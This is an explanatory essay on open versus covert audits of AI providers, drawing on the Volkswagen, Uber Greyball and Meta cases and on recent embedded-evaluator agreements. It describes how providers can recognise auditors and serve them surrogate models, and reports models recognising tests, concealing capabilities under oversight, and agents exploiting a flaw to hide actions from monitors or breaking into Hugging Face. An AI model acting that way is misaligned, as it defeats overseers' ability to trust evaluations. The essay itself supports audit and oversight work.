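# Open and Covert Audits of AI Providers: Combining Privileged Access with Undisclosed Testing

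## What auditors test and what a defeat device is

In an audit of an AI service, someone other than the company that runs it examines how the service behaves. The auditor may be a regulator, a government institute, a university group or a hired firm, and usually checks the service against a law, a safety standard or the company's own claims.

Suppose a university team wants to know how often a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice. The team can ask questions from an ordinary account and count the bad answers, but it cannot tell whether the model itself is careful or a filter catches its mistakes. To find out, it needs a version without the filter, which only the provider (the company that runs the model on its own servers and answers queries to it) can supply. But once the provider opens a special account for the team, it knows which queries come from the auditor. A dishonest provider can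 then give that account its best model and everyone else a cheaper one.

This kind of access is disclosed access, meaning the provider knows that an auditor is using it. The unfiltered version is also privileged access, meaning it goes beyond what ordinary customers get. Examples of privileged access include unreleased models, logs, and models with their safeguards removed. In covert testing, the provider does not know that a given user or query belongs to an audit. A covert tester sees only what customers see, and asking for privileged access reveals the audit.

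### The model and the service around it

Strictly, a model is a set of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that turn an input into an output. Customers use a larger system built around the model. The provider starts each conversation with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the customer usually does not see. Filters screen inputs and outputs, and routing software sends each request to one of several models. A change to any of these parts changes the service, even if the weights stay the same.

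Two auditors can therefore correctly reach different verdicts on the same chatbot if one tests the bare model, which shows what it is capable of, and the other tests the deployed system, which shows what customers are getting at the time. A provider can also cheat more conveniently in the outer layers. It can add a routing rule that sends the auditor's account to a better-behaved model without any retraining, and inspecting the weights would not reveal the rule.

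Audits also differ, separately, in how much of the system the auditor can see. With black-box access, the auditor sends queries and reads the answers. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the model's weights and internal computation. If a company keeps its weights private, white-box access requires its consent or a legal order, so in practice it is always disclosed. Black-box access can be open or covert, because the auditor can send the same query from an account the provider set up for the audit or from one the provider believes belongs to a customer. Privileged access can also be black-box. The team with the unfiltered chatbot has access that no customer has, but still sees only answers.

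### Volkswagen in the laboratory and on the road

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the standard example of a product that performed well only when tested. To approve a car, regulators run it through a fixed schedule of speeds on a chassis dynamometer, in effect a large treadmill, while instruments analyse the exhaust. Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected this test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the full emission controls on only during the test and reduced their effectiveness in all normal driving. On the road, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides (NOx), which are harmful to health, at up to 40 times the permitted level.

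During a dynamometer test, a car's wheels turn but nobody steers. Citing the US criminal charges, DieselNet, an information service on diesel engines, reports that Volkswagen engineers activated a "steering wheel angle recognition feature" in 2014 to detect tests more reliably. The charges describe two settings, a "street mode" and a cleaner "dyno mode". By 2012 engineers suspected that dyno mode was straining the exhaust system and causing hardware to fail, so in the 2014 version the car started in street mode and switched to dyno mode only when it recognised a test.

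The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, hoped to show Europeans that diesel cars could meet the stricter American emissions limits. It commissioned West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars on the road. The ICCT expected the cars to pass, and nobody had set out to catch Volkswagen. The project was small, with an award of about $69,000 according to retrospective slides (West Virginia University, 2019).

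*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014), published in May 2014, compared road and laboratory figures. The team mounted a portable analyser in each car and drove it over set routes in California. Vehicle A, a Volkswagen Jetta, had a lean NOx trap, a catalyst that stores nitrogen oxides and periodically breaks them down. Vehicle B, a Volkswagen Passat, and vehicle C, a BMW X5, injected urea into the exhaust to break down nitrogen oxides continuously. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's regulator, also ran the two Volkswagens through the official test cycle on its own dynamometer. The table gives average NOx in grams per kilometre. For the road routes, the figures in brackets are multiples of the legal limit of 0.043.

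| Test | Vehicle A (Jetta) | Vehicle B (Passat) | Vehicle C (X5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, official cycle | 0.022 | 0.016 | no test |
| Highway | 0.614 (14×) | 0.344 (8×) | 0.048 (1.1×) |
| City, Los Angeles | 0.989 (23×) | 0.809 (19×) | 0.070 (1.6×) |
| Rural, uphill and downhill | 1.505 (35×) | 0.671 (16×) | 0.409 (10×) |
| City, San Diego | 1.480 (34×) | 0.675 (16×) | no test |
| City, San Francisco | no test | 0.815 (19×) | 0.053 (1.2×) |

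Several innocent explanations do not fit the test results. The cars showed no fault codes. When the team ran its portable analyser alongside the laboratory's equipment on vehicle B, it read 0.015 g/km against the laboratory's 0.018, so the instrument was not inflating the road figures. Cold engines pollute more, but the official cycle includes a cold start and the road tests began warm, which should have made the road figures lower. Soot filters periodically burn themselves clean, which raises NOx, but on the hill route vehicle A emitted 1.38 g/km, about 32 times the limit, even in the run without such an event. Hard driving does not explain vehicle B's road emissions either, because on a more aggressive laboratory cycle, again without filter cleaning, it stayed about 97 per cent below the limit. Vehicle C, which had the same type of urea system as B, came close to the limit on every route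 except the hills.

The gap varied with driving conditions. Thompson and colleagues also drove vehicle B nearly 4,000 km between Los Angeles and Seattle, where it averaged six times the limit but fell below it on flat stretches at a steady highway speed. A tester who measured only those stretches would have found nothing wrong.

The study established a large discrepancy but did not determine its cause. The team suggested four possible causes for the difference between vehicles B and C: a different control strategy, a different catalyst material, an undersized catalyst, or urea injection tuned to save fluid. The first was closest to the truth.

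On 18 September 2015, sixteen months after the study, the EPA issued Volkswagen a notice of violation covering 2.0-litre diesels of model years 2009 to 2015. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* announced a separate state compliance letter and investigations by both agencies. According to the EPA, it added screening for defeat devices to its compliance programme a week later. In November the EPA issued a second notice, for 3.0-litre engines, and Volkswagen then told the agency that every 3.0-litre diesel it had sold in the United States since 2009 contained the device. The case eventually covered about 590,000 vehicles.

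In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felony counts and to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. Six executives and employees faced charges. In the plea agreement, Volkswagen also agreed that an attached statement of facts was true and accepted responsibility for its employees' acts, so the finding no longer depended on inference from exhaust measurements.

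### From emissions law to AI

Under Article 3(10) of Regulation (EC) 715/2007, a defeat device is an element of a car's design that senses temperature, road speed, engine speed, gear, manifold vacuum "or any other parameter" in order to switch on, adjust, delay or switch off any part of the emission controls (reproduced in RDW, *Light-Duty Vehicles*). The definition covers only elements that make those controls less effective in conditions one can reasonably expect in "normal vehicle operation and use". Article 5(2) bans such devices, with exceptions. American rules use nearly identical language but split the definition into two clauses, one for the sensing component and one for the defeat device that includes it (ICCT, 2016).

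The European text does not mention a test, so a control that switched itself off in cool weather could fall under it even if nobody had designed it with the laboratory in mind. Even so, ICCT's *Defeat device testing in the EU* describes a conclusive finding as very difficult, because an investigator has to address both the sensing and the loss of effectiveness. The West Virginia measurements had shown the loss of effectiveness but gave only a reason to look for the sensing.

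Emilio Ferrara, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, has carried the term over to AI. Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, defines it through observable behaviour. Let *M* be the model under test, let π be some measurable property of its input, and let φ be the test's stated pass criterion, for instance the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. *M* has a defeat device if three conditions hold together:

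- **Discriminator.** The property π distinguishes test inputs from ordinary ones: P_eval(π) ≠ P_deploy(π).
- **Concealed swap.** Outputs differ systematically according to whether π is present, M(· | π = 1) ≠ M(· | π = 0), and neither the model nor its operators have declared π as a trigger.
- **Favourable gap.** The expected result on φ is better in the test than in use, by at least some positive margin Δ: E_eval[φ(M)] − E_deploy[φ(M)] ≥ Δ > 0.

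In the Volkswagen case, a steering wheel that never moved could serve as π, the change of engine settings was the swap, and the difference between laboratory and road NOx emissions was the gap. Ferrara distinguishes a test's stated criterion from its intended one, which is to measure accurately what the test is about. Volkswagen's cars met the stated criterion but defeated the intended one. A model that simply does worse on unfamiliar questions does not meet the definition, because no hidden trigger controls the change.

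A declared safety refusal is a harder case for the definition, but it is not a defeat device. Suppose a chatbot recognises a request for bomb-making instructions and replies that it will not help because the request is dangerous. It has a discriminator, and its output changes when the discriminator fires. However, the provider has declared the rule and the refusal is visible, so there is no concealed swap. Customers who send the same request get the same refusal, so there is no favourable gap either. All three conditions would hold if the filter ran only for accounts that the provider had linked to auditors, while other customers received the instructions.

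One of Ferrara's examples is closer to a borderline case. A model that says it is refusing a prompt because the prompt looks like a safety test falls outside the definition, since it has declared the trigger. It may still refuse testers more often than it refuses people who disguise the same request better, which would make the auditor's score too favourable. But the stated reason at least lets the auditor know to repeat the test without the cues that gave it away.

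Ferrara's definition does not require intent. It covers devices that an operator installed and also those that, on his reading of recent experiments, emerge from training without anyone designing them. The two kinds call for different remedies. A model that has learned by itself to recognise tests can mislead an honest provider as well as the auditor, so the provider has every reason to help find the fault. The auditor cannot rely on that help when the provider built the device, and from here on "defeat device" means only this engineered kind. The device can be outside the model's weights, so for a hosted service *M* has to stand for the whole deployed system, including routing. In Ferrara's clearest case, Meta entered one version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on a public leaderboard and released another.

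The same paper proposes a black-box search for such devices. The tester keeps the task fixed and varies one kind of cue at a time: the wording of the prompt, technical data such as the endpoint, hints about who is asking, the overall mix of questions, or signs of oversight. If behaviour changes strongly with one kind of cue and little with the others, that suggests what the discriminator responds to. The method works through public interfaces, but it would miss a trigger outside these five kinds, and Ferrara presents it as a research proposal without experimental validation. He leaves identifying the discriminator itself to work on the model's internals, which requires access from the provider.

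### Why a hosted model is harder to test than a car

The emissions researchers could take the cars away and measure their emissions without Volkswagen's involvement. They chose the roads, alternated the drivers on repeated routes and measured the exhaust with their own analyser. Volkswagen's software could use only the car's sensors to detect a test, and on a public road the sensor readings were those of ordinary driving.

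No auditor can do this with a model that runs only on its provider's servers. The provider receives each query, sees the account and network address it came from, and produces the answer on its own machines. It can compare a query with everything else the account has sent and change the routing between queries, leaving the auditor nothing to take apart later. Someone who downloads openly published weights can run them in private, much as the university drove its cars, but learns only about those weights and not about the service customers use. A covert query from an ordinary-looking account is the closest equivalent to a road test, and it works only as long as the provider doesn't recognise it.

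## How a provider can recognise an auditor

A provider sees the account and network address behind a query, the interface it arrives through, who pays for the account, how many other queries came with it, and its content. Any of these can expose a covert test, and the tester usually gets no sign that the provider has recognised it.

### What gives an audit away

The surest signal is an interface or access key that exists only for auditors. A provider that gives auditors a separate endpoint from the one customers use knows that every query arriving there is a test. Regulators often audit under these conditions, since their audits are typically declared or easy to detect, as Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) note in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*.

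An ordinary account avoids that signal but comes with a name, an email address and usually a payment card. A university address or a government department's card can identify the tester before they ask a question. The ride-hailing company Uber used payment details this way. Its Greyball tool could ignore or cancel ride requests from accounts whose credit cards the company believed belonged to government workers, Fortune (2017) reported. The tool could do the same with requests made near the offices of enforcement agencies.

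An online provider can use a query's network address as a clue to where it came from. Many universities and public bodies connect through blocks of addresses registered in their own names, so the provider can trace a query sent from their offices back to them. A rented server hides the institution, but its address belongs to a data centre rather than a household or phone network.

Volume and timing are weaker evidence. A person chatting with a model asks a few questions and follows up on the answers, while a test programme may send thousands of questions, repeat the same one many times to see how much the answers vary, and never follow up. Testing may also start the day after a new model comes out or a regulator announces an inquiry. But businesses that build the model into their own software also send queries in bulk, so a provider that relied on volume alone would mistake many ordinary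 customers for auditors. The overall mix of queries, one of the cues on Ferrara's list, can also differ from normal use even when no single query looks like a test.

The wording of the questions can expose an audit, whichever account sends them. If the questions come from a published test set, the provider can look them up. Unpublished questions are safer until the auditor uses them through a disclosed account, which gives the provider a copy. If the auditor then repeats them word for word from a covert account, the provider can match them to that copy.

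Providers can also connect these signals over time. One query sent from the auditor's office network may expose everything else the same account has sent, and using the same card for two accounts links them. An auditor judging its exposure therefore has to consider an account's whole history.

The provider can also act on a weak suspicion, because its mistakes cost it little. Uber lost a fare whenever it wrongly turned away a genuine passenger. An AI provider that gives its better model to customers it wrongly suspects pays only for the extra computing, and those customers have no reason to complain.

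### Serving the auditor a substitute

A provider that suspects an audit can serve the auditor a surrogate, a compliant model in place of the one customers get. It can also leave the model alone and correct only the answers or records the auditor looks at. Or staff can step in, for example by changing a filter between test sessions to address what the auditor has just found. A surrogate alters everything the suspected account receives, so asking the same questions from an unsuspected account has a good chance of revealing it. Selective correction may alter only a handful of items, which leaves far less to find. Staff cannot keep up with thousands of queries, but they can handle problems that no automatic rule anticipated.

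Uber showed officials in Portland, Oregon, a false view of its app. The company started operating there in December 2014 without permits, and city officers tried to hail its cars to enforce the rules. According to the Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017), Uber later admitted that between 5 and 19 December it tagged 17 rider accounts and denied 29 ride requests from three of them. The bureau identified 16 of the 17 accounts as belonging to government officials.

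The officers could mistake this for bad luck. One testified that they had booked four cars at a concert hall within half an hour on 5 December, and that every driver had cancelled. The explanation became public only in March 2017, when the *New York Times* revealed the tool.

A few days later, Uber's chief security officer wrote in *An update on "greyballing"* that the technology hid the standard view of the app from chosen riders and showed them a different one (Sullivan, 2017). He said its uses included letting employees test new features, running promotions, preventing fraud, protecting drivers from physical harm and deterring riders who broke the terms of service. He also announced a ban on using it against local regulators, but warned that full enforcement would take time. By May, Uber had acknowledged using Greyball to evade officials, and Fortune (2017) relayed a Reuters report that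 the US Justice Department had opened a criminal investigation.

Because Uber admitted it, the Portland case is firm evidence that a company picked out individual officials and changed what they received. The officers got no service, whereas a surrogate model would give them an unusually good one. A surrogate would also be harder to notice, because a string of good answers would not make a tester suspicious the way four cancellations in a row might. The method still carries over to AI, since a company that can already show different versions to different users for ordinary reasons needs little more than a list of accounts to treat auditors differently.

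The bureau also checked whether Uber or its competitor Lyft had evaded inspections after April 2015, when the city began permitting both services under a pilot scheme. In the city, its officers hailed cars through the app, so a company could have sent its best drivers to accounts it had flagged. At the airport, they walked up to drivers in the waiting area, so the app did not choose the driver. The bureau found similar failures in both groups, and the drivers were similar in age and length of service. It concluded that there was no evidence of evasion, but added that this did not prove there had been none. The comparison would have missed evasion if, for instance, airport drivers were better than average to begin with.

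Portland was probably not alone. The bureau surveyed 60 other agencies in the United States, and of the 17 that replied, seven had suspected such software and four said they had evidence of it. One had only an impression that drivers took twice as long to arrive for undercover inspectors. Too few agencies replied to estimate how common the software was.

An AI provider that chooses which model is tested does not need to detect an auditor. In April 2025, Meta entered a model called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" on LMArena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. It briefly came second, according to Ferrara. Meta released a different version of Maverick to the public. LMArena ranked that version much lower, in 32nd place according to a social-media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

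In a statement reproduced in Willison (2025), LMArena objected that Meta had not interpreted its policy the way it expects providers to, and said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was tuned to please human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results and changed its rules. Meta told the technology site *The Verge* that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*.

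Meta has a partial defence. LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models, as heise online points out, and the entry's name included the word "Experimental". Meta's fine print also described it as an "experimental chat version", according to the *Verge* report in the AI Incident Database. This disclosure is hard to reconcile with Ferrara's treatment of the case as a defeat device, because his definition requires a concealed swap. The score did, however, belong to a model other than the released one. The drop in rank does not mean that the released model was worse at everything, since the votes reflect which answers people like to read.

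Because Meta had published the released model's weights, LMArena could add that version to the leaderboard without relying on Meta. If a provider keeps its model on its own servers, a leaderboard's operators have to trust the provider about which version is answering.

### Correcting only what the auditor looks at

A provider may need to change very few answers to pass an audit. Godinot and colleagues calculate how few for a fairness test of a model that makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. The auditor submits a set of cases from two groups and compares the share of each group that gets a yes. Let *d* be the true gap between the two shares, ε the largest gap that still passes, and *n*<sub>min</sub> the number of cases from the smaller group. Changing one answer can narrow the gap by at most 1/*n*<sub>min</sub>, so the number *m* of answers that the provider must change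 satisfies

*m* ≥ ⌈(|*d*| − ε) × *n*<sub>min</sub>⌉,

where the half-brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Take 400 cases, half from each group, and a gap that exceeds the limit by one percentage point. The provider has to change 0.01 × 200 = 2 answers. If the smaller group has only 50 of the 400 cases, one answer is enough. A gap ten points over the limit takes 20 changes in the evenly split set, still only 5 per cent of the answers.

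The provider leaves the deployed model unchanged and treats everyone outside the audit as before. To limit the change to the audit, it has to know which 400 cases the auditor will count and which group each person belongs to. Godinot and colleagues note that providers can often infer group membership from the rest of the data.

Meta's handling of scam advertisements in Japan is a real case of selective correction by a company's staff. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported it on 31 December 2025 from internal company documents, in an article reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In 2024, Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify the identity of all its advertisers. It knew that Japanese regulators were judging it by searching its Ad Library, a public database of the advertisements on Facebook and Instagram.

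Meta began a wider effort to reduce scam advertisements, but it also targeted that test specifically. Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users of the library searched for most. They ran those searches repeatedly and deleted the suspicious advertisements they found from both the library and the platforms. Towards the end they found fewer than 100 in a week, and none on the last four days. In the documents, teams described the aim as making problem content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Japan did not impose the verification rule.

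The company then used the method in other countries, with keyword lists meant to mimic what regulators there might search for. It also changed the library so that whenever an advertisement appeared in a new search, the company's systems checked it against the rules again. Viewing an advertisement was then enough to trigger its correction, so staff no longer had to guess the search terms.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that removing scam advertisements from the library was not misleading, because the company removed them from its platforms as well, so finding fewer in the library meant that fewer were running. He also pointed to a 50 per cent fall in users' reports of scams over the past year.

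Stone is right that these deletions were real, whereas a surrogate model would leave customers with the bad version. But he cannot infer the state of the platform from the library when staff choose what to delete based on what outsiders search for. Suppose a platform carries 10,000 scam advertisements and the regulators' searches return 300 of them. Deleting those 300 cuts the regulators' count to zero but the true number by only 3 per cent. Nobody outside Meta can say how large the difference was in Japan, since the article gives no count of the scam advertisements left there.

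The case also does not show that Meta identified individual regulators. Godinot and colleagues write that Meta monitored the keywords used by Japanese regulators, but Reuters reports that it used the most popular searches of Japanese users and believed that regulators were seeing the same results. The Reuters account is more worrying for an auditor, because hiding one's identity offers no protection if the provider can predict the questions.

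The three cases make it plausible that an AI provider would give a regulator or a government safety institute a different model from the one its customers use, since companies under pressure have done comparable things with other products. They are not evidence that this has occurred, because Meta's library and Uber's app were not AI models under test and LMArena is not a regulator. An auditor also should not attribute every misleading result to detection, since a platform can supply researchers with faulty data without singling them out.

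### When the model itself recognises the test

In the cases so far, the provider recognises the auditor through its account records, routing software or staff. A model can also recognise a test on its own from the text it receives, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, which Ferrara cites, leading models did better than chance both at telling whether they were being evaluated and at identifying the evaluation's purpose. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUC of 0.83 at telling tests from ordinary use. Given one randomly chosen example of each, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time. On this scale, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1.

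The figure is a year old and cannot be assumed to apply to models released in 2026. It also measures only recognition, and a model that can identify a test when asked may still behave as it would in ordinary use. Ferrara also reviews experiments that address behaviour more directly, including work by Meinke and colleagues (2024) in which models concealed capabilities when there were signs of oversight.

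Hiding the auditor's identity from the provider does not stop the model from recognising a test. A model normally receives only the text of the system prompt and the conversation. It does not receive the payment card details or network address unless the provider's software passes them on. A question that reads like a test will therefore read like one whichever account sends it. The auditor has to make the test material more realistic, or study the model's internals with the provider's help.

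Comparing accounts and wordings can help to separate the two problems. If an auditor repeatedly sends the same dangerous request from a disclosed account and a covert one, and only the disclosed account gets refusals, the cause is more likely to be how the provider treats the accounts, since the text was identical. If both accounts get refusals, but both get an answer when the auditor rewrites the request to sound like an ordinary customer's, the wording made the difference. The model may have recognised the original request as a test, or a provider's filter may have blocked the original wording before it reached the model. An auditor who sees only the answers cannot tell which.

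## Access by agreement: pre-release tests and embedded evaluators

A cooperating provider can settle that question by giving the auditor the model with the filter switched off. If the model still refuses the original wording, the refusal comes from the model itself. The provider can also grant access that no customer gets, such as to unreleased models, weights, training records, the model's unedited reasoning and interviews with the staff who built it. Because this access is given by agreement, the provider has a say in who looks, for how long and what they may publish.

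### What only the provider can supply

When a model refuses a request, the customer often can't tell whether it lacks the ability to help or its safeguards blocked the answer. The difference matters because anyone who steals the model or bypasses its safeguards can use whatever abilities it has. Evaluators who want to measure those abilities ask for a version without the safeguards.

Stephen Casper and colleagues made the general argument for deeper access in a 2024 paper, *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) summarise it in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. An auditor who can only question a model can ask a limited number of questions, chosen from those the auditor happens to think of. Explanations based on answers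 alone can also get the cause wrong, for instance by attributing a refusal to the model when it came from a filter. Casper and colleagues therefore wanted auditors to see the model's internals and to know how its developer trained it and what filters surrounded it.

The RUSI report sorts access into three levels, using a scheme that other researchers had developed.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | What it is good for |
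|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Answers, refusals, basic documentation | Basic outside assurance, finding some vulnerabilities |
| AL2, grey-box | Probabilities of each output word, raw reasoning, system prompts, further training on the evaluator's own examples, some internal activity | Drawing out abilities that ordinary questions miss |
| AL3, white-box | Weights, all internal activity, training data, design documents, the developer's own test findings | Probably the most accurate risk assessment |

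A higher access level does not always require more privileged access. Querying an unreleased model counts only as AL1, even though it requires the provider's agreement. A covert tester can get part of AL2 by buying fine-tuning, where a provider sells it to ordinary customers.

Access to a model's raw reasoning can help evaluators detect evaluation awareness. Many current models write out intermediate steps before answering, but customers often see only a summary. An evaluator who can read the full text, called the raw chain of thought, may find a remark that the question looks like a test, which the answer alone would not reveal.

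Each step up the scale also increases the risk to the provider. Hurel and colleagues list seven kinds of security risk, including theft of the model, stolen evaluator passwords and access that continues after the evaluation ends. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some from AI companies, and Google supported the project. They describe developers restricting access for fear of such losses while evaluators go without the information they need, and there is no common definition of "sufficient" access to resolve the disagreement. The fears are reasonable, but a provider with something to hide could cite the same risks, and an evaluator would have trouble telling whether the concern was sincere.

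### Testing before release

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, test models before release. Both work with OpenAI under voluntary agreements, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), so OpenAI can refuse a request or provide less access than an institute wants. Hurel and colleagues report that AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025.

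In 2025, AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, and in the then unreleased GPT-5. According to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*, OpenAI supplied prototypes, internal policy documents, versions of the models with some protections removed, and access to the chain of thought of its monitoring models. The two sides met weekly. AISI sent more than a dozen vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded with engineering fixes, changes to its policy enforcement and some retraining.

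Private evaluators often have to work faster. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models know about biology, agreed on five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its 2026 release but got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. SecureBio cut the scope of its work. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Four days of testing may reveal a dangerous ability, but finding none in that time is weak evidence that the model has none.

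Another evaluator, the non-profit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI gave METR the final version of the model, raw chains of thought and what METR (2026) calls a "railfree" version, presumably one without guardrails. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and its post opens with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. OpenAI could therefore have blocked parts of the post, and readers cannot tell whether it did.

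METR has also tried an arrangement that does not depend on release dates. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and non-public information on how its staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. Covert testing could not have replaced this access because the models were not available to customers.

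### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is employed by an outside organisation but works on the provider's premises, with access to some of its internal systems. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each placed one researcher at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 to examine how the company monitors its own AI agents. The researchers saw internal code and documentation and could talk to some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, one of which agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. Covert queries could not have replaced this review, because customers cannot see the monitoring system.

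OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. The company escorted both researchers and gave them devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and METR and Redwood were not allowed to disclose the redactions independently.

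The two groups also investigated a July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI first allowed two days on site. Reuters reported in October 2026 that the work grew to six days over three visits, and that the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. This is a good argument for staying longer, because a visitor with two days would have had to work from the incomplete set.

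In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give embedded evaluators the access of an employee. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same on 12 September. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. NPR pointed out that Accenture also has a deal with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses. Neither company addressed the possible conflict of interest in its press release.

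OpenAI then published principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they include time for the company to fix problems before publication. Such a delay protects customers when a flaw is easy to exploit, but it also lets the provider choose what state its product is in when the problems become public.

Negotiations over publication were harder than the pledges suggested. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control, because they feared that reports or departing evaluators would reveal trade secrets. By 8 October, Anthropic appeared to have softened its position. It told Reuters that its previous evaluators had controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI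 said it sought only to have confidential information redacted, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether reports had major redactions.

Formal terms may not be the main constraint on evaluators. METR and Redwood said they edited the structure, emphasis and tone of the Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by the findings and said that, apart from redacted non-public information, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they also said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted the report. A contract guaranteeing editorial independence would not remove that pressure, because evaluators would still depend on developers to invite them again.

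### The November agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on the assessors' own statements and on quotations from the announcement in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and the newsletter thezvi.

| Assessor | Task | Time and output |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
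| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training by reward | A second study, of monitoring, still to be agreed |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception | Six weeks from early December; one public report |
| Goodfire | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some published findings |

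Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published the terms of its access to OpenAI in unusual detail. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will see raw chains of thought, selected internal tests and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs. They will work with a handful of models, at least one of them internal only. OpenAI pays for the computing but does not pay Transluce, and it must approve each staff member. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models. The complete version of the findings goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says the access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

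These terms improve on the summer pilot in one respect, which is that readers of the Transluce and Apollo reports should at least learn roughly what is missing from them. Transluce can tell the public if redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it will list what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo, which specialises in testing whether models scheme against their developers, can explain how redactions limit its findings, and OpenAI may not redact something merely because it is unfavourable.

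Critics compared the agreements with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that nobody would see OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed in October. METR had said that outside researchers would ideally have the same code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI. However, METR sets its own priorities within the chosen training run.

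OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list.

For an audit meant to catch a dishonest provider, the rules on staff contact matter most. An engineer who had written a routing rule for auditors' accounts could expose it in one conversation. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Apollo also cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which is a useful safeguard, but an engineer worried about losing their job is unlikely to speak up under these terms.

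According to thezvi, which warned of a chilling effect, OpenAI had also recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during an outside collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside evaluators of the Hugging Face attack. He called the promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly.

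### The case for deep access

Supporters of these arrangements believe that a provider usually wants to know what is wrong with its product, so treating it as a suspect would waste its help. They see most failures as honest mistakes, some of which a developer working fast will miss. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outside assessments validate safety claims and protect against blind spots. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, adds that assessors who apply their own methods can check whether a safety conclusion holds under a different kind of test and can provide expertise the developer lacks.

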